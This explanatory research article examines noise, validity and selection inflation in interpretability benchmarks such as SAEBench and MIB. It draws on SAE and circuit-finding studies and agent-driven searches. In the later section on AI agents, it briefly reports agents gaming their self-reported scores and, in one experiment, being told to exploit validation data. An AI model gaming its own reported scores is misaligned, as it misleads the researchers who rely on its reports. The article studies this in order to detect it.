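Chanin studied the effect of training by scoring two groups of SAEs at intervals as they trained on Gemma-2-2B. The first group had four very different SAEs, two with a design called BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 directions active at once. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 snapshots.

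For each metric, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between snapshots of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.8 to 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and 1.8 for automated descriptions. The metrics also tended to rank the four SAEs similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44.

Researchers often compare much smaller changes to a single design, so the second group contained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested subsets of its directions to each reconstruct the activations on their own. The variants differed only in the number of subset sizes sampled at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds on 300 million tokens and analysed nine snapshots of each of the 12 SAEs.

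He then split the variance of each metric into the shares due to differences between variants, between training seeds for the same variant, and between snapshots from the same training run.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 direction | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
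| TPP, 10 directions removed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| SCR, 10 directions removed | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, 1 direction | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

Only 7 of the 34 scores that Chanin examined, counting each setting separately, had a variant share above 0.20, a level that simulations of pure noise exceeded less than once in 1,000 trials. Four of the seven measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. The other three were the overall RAVEL score and sae-probes with one and with five directions. The average rank correlation between metrics fell to 0.08, and even sparse probing with one direction and sparse probing with ten tended to rank the variants in opposite orders.

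On nine of the 34 scores, a different variant scored best under each of the three training seeds. These were SCR with 5, 10 and 50 directions removed, TPP with 10, 20 and 100 removed, sparse probing with one direction, sae-probes with 16, and the part of RAVEL that measures the intended change. Nine is fewer than expected by chance, since randomly chosen winners would all differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin therefore treats the count as an illustration of noise, not as separate evidence.

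A low variant share may mean that the metric is too noisy to detect a real difference, or that the variants are equally good at what it measures. The four variants had the same order of reconstruction error for every seed, so they do differ in reconstruction, but they may still isolate concepts equally well.

In either case, a developer who trains each variant once and keeps the highest scorer will often choose by luck. Re-evaluating the winner would not always reveal this, because most of the variation in sparse probing with one direction comes from the training run. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, whom Chanin cites, found that SAEs trained from different seeds share only about 30% of their features.

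These results show noise and how selection inflation could arise, but they do not measure how much selection inflation published comparisons contain. They also come from one language model and three training seeds, and the SAEs in the second group may still have been improving after 300 million tokens.

### Do the scores follow known quality?

How much a metric varies does not determine whether it is right on average. To test whether the metrics were right, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could calculate. He could not do this with a real language model, because nobody knows the true set of concepts it represents. Instead, he used SynthSAEBench, which he had developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It produces artificial activations by adding up a few of 16,384 known directions at a time.

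He trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had room for 4,096 directions, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent ones. To measure quality, he matched the learned directions to true ones and averaged how closely the pairs aligned. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. RAVEL and automated descriptions need real text, so he could not test them this way.

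The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the measured quality of the trained SAEs:

| Metric | Settings | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, frequent concepts | 1, 4, 16 directions | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP, frequent concepts | 10, 100, 500 removed | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare concepts | 10, 100, 500 removed | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
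| SCR, frequent concepts | 10, 100, 500 removed | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks SAE quality fairly well but does not separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 directions, almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy on single frequent concepts, even though their average alignment with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR's correlation with SAE quality is positive with 10 directions removed but clearly negative with 500, where better SAEs tend to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions. Even with only 10 directions removed, it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At the same setting, TPP has almost no correlation with quality on concepts that an SAE should have learned. It does correlate with quality on rare concepts that the SAE had no room for, where Chanin expected no correlation.

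The SAEs trained on Gemma gave another reason for doubt, because some of their scores, taken at face value, would mean that training made them worse. TPP with 50 or more directions removed declined during training for all four SAEs in the first group. SCR with 10 removed declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which need not separate concepts more cleanly. That could be a defence of the metrics, but it is less convincing for SCR because the synthetic results don't depend on any assumption about training. The evidence conflicts for TPP with 500 directions removed. The score declines during training on Gemma, but on the synthetic SAEs it has a correlation of +0.60 with one measure of quality and −0.49 with a second, which checks whether directions are active at the right times.

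The failures of SCR and TPP are mainly problems of validity, which fresh test items would not cure.

One of Chanin's arguments is weaker than the rest because it relies on rank correlations that were each computed from only five trained SAEs, and such correlations can vary widely by chance. On three altered versions of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, a range he considers too wide for noise in the sampled tasks to explain. The synthetic data may also differ from a real language model in ways that affect how well the metrics work.

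### Scrambled and random SAEs

Another way to test a metric is to apply it to a deliberately broken SAE. An SAE's encoder determines which directions are active, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained Gemma SAE with about 16,000 directions, so that active directions no longer contributed what they had been trained to represent. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same average number of active directions. To save computing time, he used fewer datasets for some metrics and ran each metric three times.

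| Metric | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 directions | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 directions | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 directions removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 directions removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder hardly affected the first three metrics, because they use only the encoder. An SAE could therefore score well on all three and be useless for editing a model. SCR and RAVEL easily detected the damage, so SCR has some value even though it ranks working SAEs badly. TPP also fell, but the trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over the three runs, so that drop is less certain.

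The random SAE did worse than the trained one on all six metrics, but it reached 74% accuracy on both probing metrics. If guessing gives 50% on sparse probing, the random SAE had about two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. A probing accuracy of 74% may therefore look like partial success even if the SAE has learned nothing.

According to Chanin's summary, Anton Korznikov and colleagues found in *Sanity checks for sparse autoencoders* (2026) that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated descriptions, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE did not come close to matching trained ones. The results may differ because the two teams built their baselines differently, since a baseline can randomise all of an SAE or only part of it.

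If a random baseline scores as well as a trained SAE, the metric cannot show that training found anything useful. The metric could again have a validity problem, or the trained SAE could be poor. The result would not be evidence of adaptive overfitting, because nobody tuned the random baseline to the test items.

### More tasks and simpler baselines

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a much wider range of probing tasks in *Are sparse autoencoders useful?* (2025). Their work led to the 113 datasets in sae-probes. Chanin reports that their SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression probes trained directly on the model's activations. This held when training data were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind report from the same year, also cited by Chanin, found something similar on a safety-related probing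 task.

SAEBench might not reveal this weakness because it ranks SAEs against one another, so an SAE can come first in the suite and still lose to a simpler method. The probing study therefore shows that a lead within the suite need not mean an advantage on a wider range of tasks. It does not show that the SAEs' original scores were inflated, because showing that would require fresh items from the original tasks.

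Chanin's reseed results give an example of how the choice of tasks can affect a comparison between SAEs. On SAEBench's ordinary sparse probing with one direction, the Gemma SAE with 16,000 directions had an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 72.2% for the one with 65,000. These are averages over five runs, and the gap is much larger than reseed noise. On sae-probes, which uses a larger collection of datasets, both SAEs scored 76.3%. Sae-probes also trains its probes differently, so the datasets may not be the only reason the gap disappeared.

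### What MIB's private test sets show

Chanin's audit of SAEBench provides no direct evidence about adaptive overfitting, because he did not rebuild the benchmark from new data and retest published methods, the way Recht's team did for ImageNet. The public and private splits in MIB's 2025 shared task come closer to providing such evidence.

MIB has two circuit metrics. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR, higher is better) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the *circuit-model distance* (CMD, lower is better) is the area between the curve and 1.

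*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both public and private scores. It tests three ways of combining circuit-finding methods. The parallel version averages the importance scores from three fast methods. The sequential version uses one fast method's scores to start a slower, more precise method, with settings tuned on the validation items. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. The baseline is the fast method that had done best overall in MIB.

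The table gives public and then private CPR:

| Method | GPT-2, completing names | Qwen-2.5, completing names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.85, 1.89 | 1.63, 1.73 | 1.16, 1.15 |
| Sequential | 2.22, 2.37 | 1.62, 1.71 | 0.99, 1.16 |
| Parallel | 2.06, 2.11 | 1.83, 1.88 | 0.99, 0.79 |
| Hybrid | 2.23, 2.43 | 1.83, 1.88 | 1.22, 1.19 |

On the name task, all eight private scores were higher than the public ones, although the private sentences use new names and objects. Overfitting to the public items would have made the private scores lower. The hybrid's average lead over the baseline was 0.21 on the public items and 0.24 on the private ones.

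The multiple-choice task has only 50 items in each test set. The two methods tied on the public items, but on the private items the parallel method's score fell by 0.20 and the sequential method's rose by 0.17. This looks more like noise than overfitting, because overfitting should not raise a private score.

On CMD, the hybrid's small lead on the public test set disappeared because its average was 0.03 on both test sets, while the baseline's improved from 0.04 to 0.03. Mondorf and colleagues warn that they could not reproduce the published baseline scores exactly, so small differences between the test sets may come from differences in how people ran the evaluation.

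### A lead that shrank

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (the teams' papers share a main title), Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) changed the step that selects a circuit's connections after a method has scored their importance. They resampled the training data, discarded connections whose estimated effect was not reliably positive or negative, and replaced MIB's step-by-step selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. They used the validation items to choose the best combination of techniques.

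On CPR, their method's average lead over the baseline was 0.147 on the validation items and 0.024 on the public test items, across six combinations of model and task. The lead shrank in all six. For three of them, it is also possible to calculate a private lead, using the baseline scores that Mondorf and colleagues list as private:

| Model and task | Lead on validation items | Lead on public test items | Lead on private test items |
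|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, completing names | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5, completing names | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.11 |

Adaptive overfitting or selection inflation would produce this pattern, and none of the other results comes closer to showing either. Another possible explanation is that the validation and test items differ, or that the team evaluated them differently. On GPT-2, the baseline's own CPR fell from 2.93 on the validation items to 2.49 on the public test items, although the team had not tuned it. Luck in choosing between a few combinations is unlikely to explain such a large loss on the name task, which has 10,000 validation items. Luck is more plausible on the 50 multiple-choice items.

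The private comparison is even less reliable. The leaderboard entry combined three techniques, while the validation and public figures are for two of them. The public scores also seem to be on a different scale, since the same baseline has a public CPR of 2.49 on GPT-2 in one team's paper and 1.85 in the other's. Arad and colleagues' summary of the competition lists slightly different private baseline scores, which would make the three private leads 0.04, 0.08 and −0.12. Their average is still close to zero.

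One private result was much worse than the rest. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, the edge-selection entry had a CMD of 0.45. The baselines in the competition report scored between 0.09 and 0.16, except for a random ranking of components, which scored 0.74.

The paper by Nikankin and colleagues gives no public-set score to compare with this result. They tested only GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 because the optimisation was too slow for larger models. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published scores whether the method did well on the public items for Llama-3.1 and then failed on the private ones.

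One plausible explanation is that the entry's method did not carry over to a new model. The team found that the best proportion of connections with positive effects varied between models and tasks, so a value that suited one model could be poor for another. Another plausible explanation is chance, since the private test set has only 50 items. The entry still beat the main baseline on CPR for this task, scoring 1.22 against 1.05.

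The 0.09 used in the comparison may be a public score. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private, but several of the baseline figures are identical to those that Mondorf and colleagues list as public. This would matter for the comparison only if the true private score were several times as high.

### Faults that private items do not reveal

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a submitted method that scores entire paths through a model instead of single connections. On the name task with GPT-2, its private CPR was 2.24, well above the baseline. With Qwen-2.5 on the same task, it was 0.35, compared with at least 1.63 for the baseline. Both scores come from private items, so the gap points to a failure on a different model, not to overfitting.

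In the competition's other track, one team extended DAS, the leading method for locating variables, with non-linear functions. On RAVEL with Llama-3.1, the share of interventions that changed the model's answer about a city's country as intended rose from 58% to 70%, averaged over layers. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method of this kind may find almost any variable, including ones the model does not use.

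An explanation can also be unstable even when its score is steady. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports tests of ACDC, a circuit-finding method that searches backwards through a model's layers. Changing only the order in which ACDC considered components within each layer produced substantially different circuits. Nikankin and colleagues found a related problem in the importance scores used to build many circuits. Across ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of connections for GPT-2's name task switched between a positive and a negative estimated effect, as did 6.5% for Qwen-2.5's multiple-choice task. Noise of this kind affects the circuit itself, so it matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works and not only how well a circuit scores.

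Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, used an AI agent to rerun 30 interpretability projects, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects, and humans only ten. A project failed a check if any of three automated runs found a fault. Many of the failures came from missing packages or errors in loading models. Such faults prevent others from checking a result, but they do not show that the result was inflated.

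## How large could the inflation be on a small suite, and could it be detected?

In the MIB competition, a few leads shrank on private items, but the smallest test sets were too noisy for us to tell why. We can still calculate how much selection inflation to expect, because it depends only on the noise in a score, the true differences between the candidates, and the number of candidates.

### The winner's expected luck

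Suppose a researcher tries m versions of a method and keeps the one with the highest test score. The versions' population scores vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and each test score adds noise with standard deviation σ. If everything is normal and independent, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The test scores have variance σ² + τ², so the highest of them lies on average c(m)·√(σ² + τ²) above μ. Here c(m) is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution.
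2. A version may score above μ because it is good or because it was lucky. On average, luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of its lead over μ.
3. Multiplying the winner's lead by this share gives

expected selection inflation = c(m) · σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

The value of c(m) is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The rest of the winner's lead, c(m)·τ²/√(σ² + τ²), is real, so picking the top scorer tends to select a better method even though its score is inflated.

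Now take 20 versions with an average population accuracy of 80%. On n items, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.4/√n. The table gives the expected inflation in percentage points:

| Test items | Noise σ | Equally good versions | True scores vary, τ = 2 points | Equally good, agreeing on 85% of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 7.2 |

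The normal approximation is a little too high for 50 items, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. An exact binomial calculation gives 9.9 points instead of 10.6.

True differences shrink the inflation only when they are large compared with the noise. On 50,000 items, a true spread of two points nearly eliminates the inflation, and the winner is really about 3.7 points better than average. On 50 items, the same spread barely reduces the inflation, and the winner appears 11 points better than average but is really only 1.2 points better.

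Shared errors also shrink the inflation, because they don't affect which version scores highest. If the versions' errors have correlation ρ, σ²(1 − ρ) replaces σ² in the formula. For methods with 80% accuracy that agree on 85% of items, ρ is about 0.53, which cuts the inflation by almost a third.

All these figures are illustrative. The number of versions is invented, and the inflation can be larger than the formula predicts if a researcher builds each version on the last one that scored well by chance.

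### What the formula gives for SAEBench

SAEBench's metrics are not simple accuracies, but the reseed noise that Chanin measured can take the place of σ. The table assumes that the candidates are equally good:

| Metric | Average score | Reseed noise | Inflation, best of 20 | Inflation, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 500 directions removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| TPP, 50 directions removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.068 |
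| Sparse probing, 1 direction | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| sae-probes, 5 directions | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

For TPP, the best of 20 equally good SAEs would beat the average score by about 40% through luck alone. This figure is rough because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. The true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

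This kind of inflation takes little work to detect. A researcher can score the winner again with fresh seeds and report the new average, which excludes the lucky seeds that helped it win. Rerunning does not remove luck in the choice of datasets, because every run uses the same ones.

Which variation counts as noise also depends on the claim. Someone releasing one particular SAE can choose one from a lucky training run, because its advantage is real if it persists on new items. But if they claim that their design is better than another, σ should also include the variation between training runs. For sparse probing with one direction, training seeds accounted for most of the variance among Chanin's similar SAEs, so the inflation in a claim about designs could be much larger than the table shows.

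It is also easy to underestimate m. *GeNeX* (2026), which proposes a way to combine networks without overfitting the validation data, multiplies the number of candidates by the number of times the developer checks each one during training. Twenty training runs with ten checks each give 200 scores to choose from, but scores from the same run are similar, so together they count for less than 200 independent draws. Even a very short search can have an effect. In their test-tuning experiment, Fregonara and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage after about three configurations on MNIST-1D and MRPC, and about 13 on CIFAR-10.

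### Are published gains larger than this?

Some leads are clearly too large to come from picking the best of many methods, such as prompting's 0.35 lead over ReFT-r1 in steering on AxBench. AxBench scores each answer from 0 to 2 and averages over 500 concepts, so the noise in an average is at most about 0.045 if the concepts are independent. Picking the best of 20 equally good methods would then inflate the top score by no more than about 0.08.

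Probes for detecting misuse provide a more direct comparison. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks. It trained each design from 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, and scored it on separate test sets. The chosen seed's test loss was lower than the median seed's by 0.008 on average across designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. The best design's median seed had a test loss of 0.025, against 0.064 for a simple linear probe, and that difference of 0.039 is far larger than the gain from choosing a good seed.

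But the leading designs' scores were too close to show which was best. When the team resampled their results, the probe they had selected for further experiments beat one of the main alternatives only 51% of the time. They also noted that the seed that scored best on the test data often did much better than the one they had chosen. If they had reported that seed, part of its apparent advantage would have been selection inflation.

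SAE research often depends on comparisons between closely matched SAEs. Chanin describes progress on SAE designs as a series of small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty or activation function, each relying on benchmark scores for support. A claimed SCR gain of 0.04 with 500 directions removed would be no larger than the gain expected by chance from picking the best of 20 candidates. The same gain on sae-probes would be ten times as large as the chance gain expected from reseed noise.

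Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot showed in 2010 that a noisy selection score can lead researchers to overfit when they choose between models, and that the effect can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

### When an AI agent runs the search

An AI agent can try hundreds or thousands of versions in the time a person takes to try 20. The extra versions alone raise inflation much less than proportionally, because c(m) grows slowly. Going from 20 equally good versions to 1,000 raises the expected inflation from 0.3 to 0.6 points on 50,000 items and from 2.4 to 4.1 points on 1,000 items. On 50 items, the exact figure rises from 9.9 to 15.8 points.

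Agents also read each score before they write the next version, so the worst case for adaptive reuse applies to them. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an example with very little data. A coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models. The evaluation fitted each method the agent proposed to five models and measured its error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw only the resulting validation error.

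Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Nearly all the apparent progress was therefore specific to the six models. A single held-out model gives only a rough estimate of the true error, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a difference this large. The agent could also choose which 32 tasks to use, from about 10²⁷ possible sets, so its method lacked the protection against overfitting that a short description gives.

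The Gemini probe project used a much larger search. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs so far, generated and scored about 2,500 probe designs. It closed about half of the gap in test error between the initial design and the best possible probe performance, but the test error improved less than the validation error had suggested. The researchers attribute much of the early drop in validation error to "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit their metric. They reduced this noise by scoring each design with several seeds. The test data was also deliberately different from the validation data, which may explain part of the shortfall.

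The evidence is more reassuring when agents have plenty of validation data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave Claude agents eight machine learning problems. Each problem had at least 5,000 validation examples (in one case, five million tokens of text) and a separate holdout of the same size. One agent developed a model using validation scores. A second agent summarised the first agent's strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, and a third tried to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data.

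The 32-token prompts largely preserved performance. For a language model with about 30 non-standard choices, 16 tokens were enough, but eight gave clearly worse results. This supports Arora and Zhang's explanation that successful methods have short descriptions. Agents also did at least as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

To check that the method could detect overfitting, the team gave agents access to the validation data and told them to do whatever it took to maximise the validation score. At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Those advantages disappeared when fresh agents followed the short prompts. In this experiment, the method could therefore distinguish deliberate exploitation from ordinary tuning.

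Its guarantees still depend on the number of items. With 5,000 items, up to 50 attempts and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues can limit the error to 2.4 points for the first successful model and 4.7 points for the seventh. With 50 items, the same calculation gives limits of 24 and 47 points.

Agents that compete on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, face a similar problem when they choose a final submission. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) raised their agents' medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7% on a smaller version of the benchmark by improving how the agents search. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that Toledo's team also found that choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 points. *AIRA_2* attributes this gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores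 and to using the same validation data to improve models and to pick the winner.

The agents had evidently produced better submissions than the ones they chose. But a submission chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test items, so a selection rule that doesn't use test scores could probably not recover the full 9 to 13 points. The figure also doesn't measure how far the validation scores exceeded the test scores.

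### An agent that tuned sparse autoencoders

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a 2026 post by one of SynthSAEBench's developers, describes the closest case to the reuse of an interpretability suite. He asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on this synthetic benchmark and left it running in a loop. In each round, Claude proposed an idea, implemented it, trained an SAE and wrote a report.

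The main score was F1, which here measures how reliably each SAE direction is active when the matching true direction is. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had reported 0.88 for the best design they tested. Claude reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from the developer. The average alignment between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One improvement adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper to refine the SAE's first estimate of which directions are active.

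The gains did not clearly carry over to SAEs for language models. On SAEBench, the 2010 algorithm seemed to fail at the strength that had worked best on synthetic data, and at lower strengths its effect was hard to distinguish from noise. The metrics often gave conflicting results. The developer estimates that a proper test of one change could easily cost more than $1,000 in compute, and he suspects that Claude had optimised too far for the one synthetic model.

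A reader who had worked on the Gemini probes suspected that many such gains from automated research are noise, and the developer agreed that some of his own results probably were. Another reader reported an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark, using a group of Claude agents and a different technique. He had not tested that technique on SAEBench either.

Adaptive overfitting to particular test items is probably a minor part of this, because the benchmark can generate as many fresh activations as needed. The improvements seem more likely to suit one set of 16,384 directions and the way those directions occur together. Fresh items from the same synthetic model would not reveal this kind of specialisation to a task.

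Withholding the scoring data prevents agents from adapting to it within a run, but it does not remove ordinary noise. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Tan, He and colleagues ask agents to find the direction in a finished SAE that best represents each of 20 concepts. The agents test candidates on texts they write themselves, submit one direction per concept, and never see the scoring texts. The top three agents scored 65.8, 65.4 and 65.0, with standard deviations between runs as high as 2.2 points.

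### How to rebuild a suite

The replications of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 suggest how researchers could look for adaptive overfitting in an interpretability suite:

1. They draw new items from the original sources with the original code and filters, and complete the new sets before scoring any method on them. For sparse probing, these could be unused biographies and reviews. For name completion, they could be new sentences from the same templates.
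2. They rerun the published methods on both the old and the new items, using the same software, the published settings and several seeds. MIB's baseline scores show how easily differences in evaluation can look like differences between test sets.
3. They include controls that nobody tuned on the suite, such as SAE designs that are older than it and simple logistic regression.
4. They plot new scores against old ones and examine the slope and the rankings. They also check whether the tuned methods lost more than the controls.

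The slope is harder to interpret on a small suite than it was for ImageNet. Noise in the old scores flattens the line even without tuning, because the methods with the highest old scores were partly lucky. If the errors are independent, the expected slope is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the methods' population scores and σ is that of the sampling error in their old scores. If the population scores average 80% and τ is four points, the expected slope is nearly 1 with 50,000 old items, 0.91 with 1,000 and only 0.33 with 50. If the methods agree on 85% of items, their errors are correlated and less of the noise affects the comparison, but the expected slope with 50 items is still only 0.52.

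A slope below one on a small suite is therefore weak evidence of adaptive overfitting. A second new test set of the same size as the old one would help. Comparing the two new sets would show how much noise alone flattens the slope, and a clearly lower slope between the old set and a new one would suggest that reuse had flattened it further.

Rankings are also unreliable on small suites. If two methods are two points apart in population score and agree on 85% of items, the worse one will lead about 36% of the time on 50 items and about 5% of the time on 1,000. A few swaps between neighbouring methods on MIB's multiple-choice task would therefore mean very little.

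### How many items and tasks would this take?

Suppose a method scores around 80% and reuse has inflated its old score by three points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the 5% significance level, which requires the gap to be at least 2.80 times its standard error. With n items in each of two independent test sets, this gives

n = 2.80² × 2 × (0.8 × 0.2) / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

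This assumes that the researchers can choose the size of both sets, but the old set already exists. If it has 1,000 items, the smallest detectable gap is about 3.5 points, however many new items they collect. With 50 old items, it is about 16 points. Reliably detecting a three-point gap for a single method requires an old set of at least 1,400 items.

Pairing makes better use of the same items. Instead of asking whether one method's score fell, researchers can ask whether its lead over a control shrank. This cancels any difference in difficulty that affects both methods equally, and the noise depends only on the items where one method is right and the other wrong:

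| Comparison between old and new sets | Items needed in each set for a change of 3 points |
|---|---|
| One method's score | 2,800 |
| Lead over a control, 85% agreement | 2,600 |
| Lead over a control, 95% agreement | 870 |
| Lead over a control, 97% agreement | 520 |

When methods agree on 85% of items, pairing saves few items, though it still removes the shared difference in difficulty. Pairing helps much more when the methods are closely related, such as two versions of the same probe. Averaging over groups of methods can further reduce the number of items needed. With ten tuned methods and ten controls that all agree with one another on 85% of items, about 260 items per set would be enough to detect a three-point difference between the groups. This estimate is optimistic because tuned methods of the same type probably share some mistakes that the controls do not make.

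Adding more items cannot make up for having few original tasks. If the gap has standard deviation s across tasks, the average gap must exceed 9.0s with two tasks (as in SCR), 1.2s with five and 0.19s with 113 for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Two tasks are therefore almost useless for drawing a general conclusion, unless their gaps are nearly identical.

New tasks would instead test whether the methods' advantages extend beyond the suite. As a precedent, *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) describes automated machine learning competitions in which participants developed their software using a public leaderboard and several datasets, and the organisers then ranked the final versions by running them on new datasets. *AMLB* itself compares nine systems on 104 tasks, and warns that researchers who select their own datasets may use too few or present cherry-picked results.

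### Synthetic models as a source of fresh tests

New labelled text is expensive, but a synthetic model can supply unlimited test items. SynthSAEBench generates each artificial activation as follows:

1. It draws one random number for each of the 16,384 directions. The numbers have built-in correlations, so that some directions tend to be active together.
2. A direction becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold, which depends on how common that direction should be.
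3. Each active direction gets a random strength.
4. Some directions form a hierarchy, in which a narrow concept can be active only if its broader parent is. If two concepts with the same parent would both be active, only one remains.
5. The activation is the sum of all the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.

One graphics processor can produce hundreds of thousands of activations per second, so sampling error in the test items becomes negligible.

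Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training each SAE on 200 million activations, which takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor. They found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the true directions best even though they reconstructed activations poorly, which matches the pattern on SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better without learning the true directions. The better reconstruction would have looked like progress to someone without access to those directions.

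Users can change the synthetic model itself, which is the most useful feature for testing adaptive overfitting. An organiser could generate 40 models with different correlations, hierarchies and frequencies, publish 20 for development and keep the other 20 hidden. Developers would submit a training recipe, and the organiser would use it to train a new SAE on each hidden model. At the recommended size, this would take five to seven hours of processor time per recipe. Because the public and hidden models come from the same generator, consistently lower scores on the hidden ones would point to reuse rather than a distribution gap. The developer who ran the Claude experiment plans to build a suite of varied synthetic models for a similar reason.

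Such a suite would still test only the kinds of structure its designers thought to include. SynthSAEBench assumes that concepts correspond to directions that add linearly, which may not closely match real language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present it as a minimum test. An SAE design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, though passing does not guarantee that it will.
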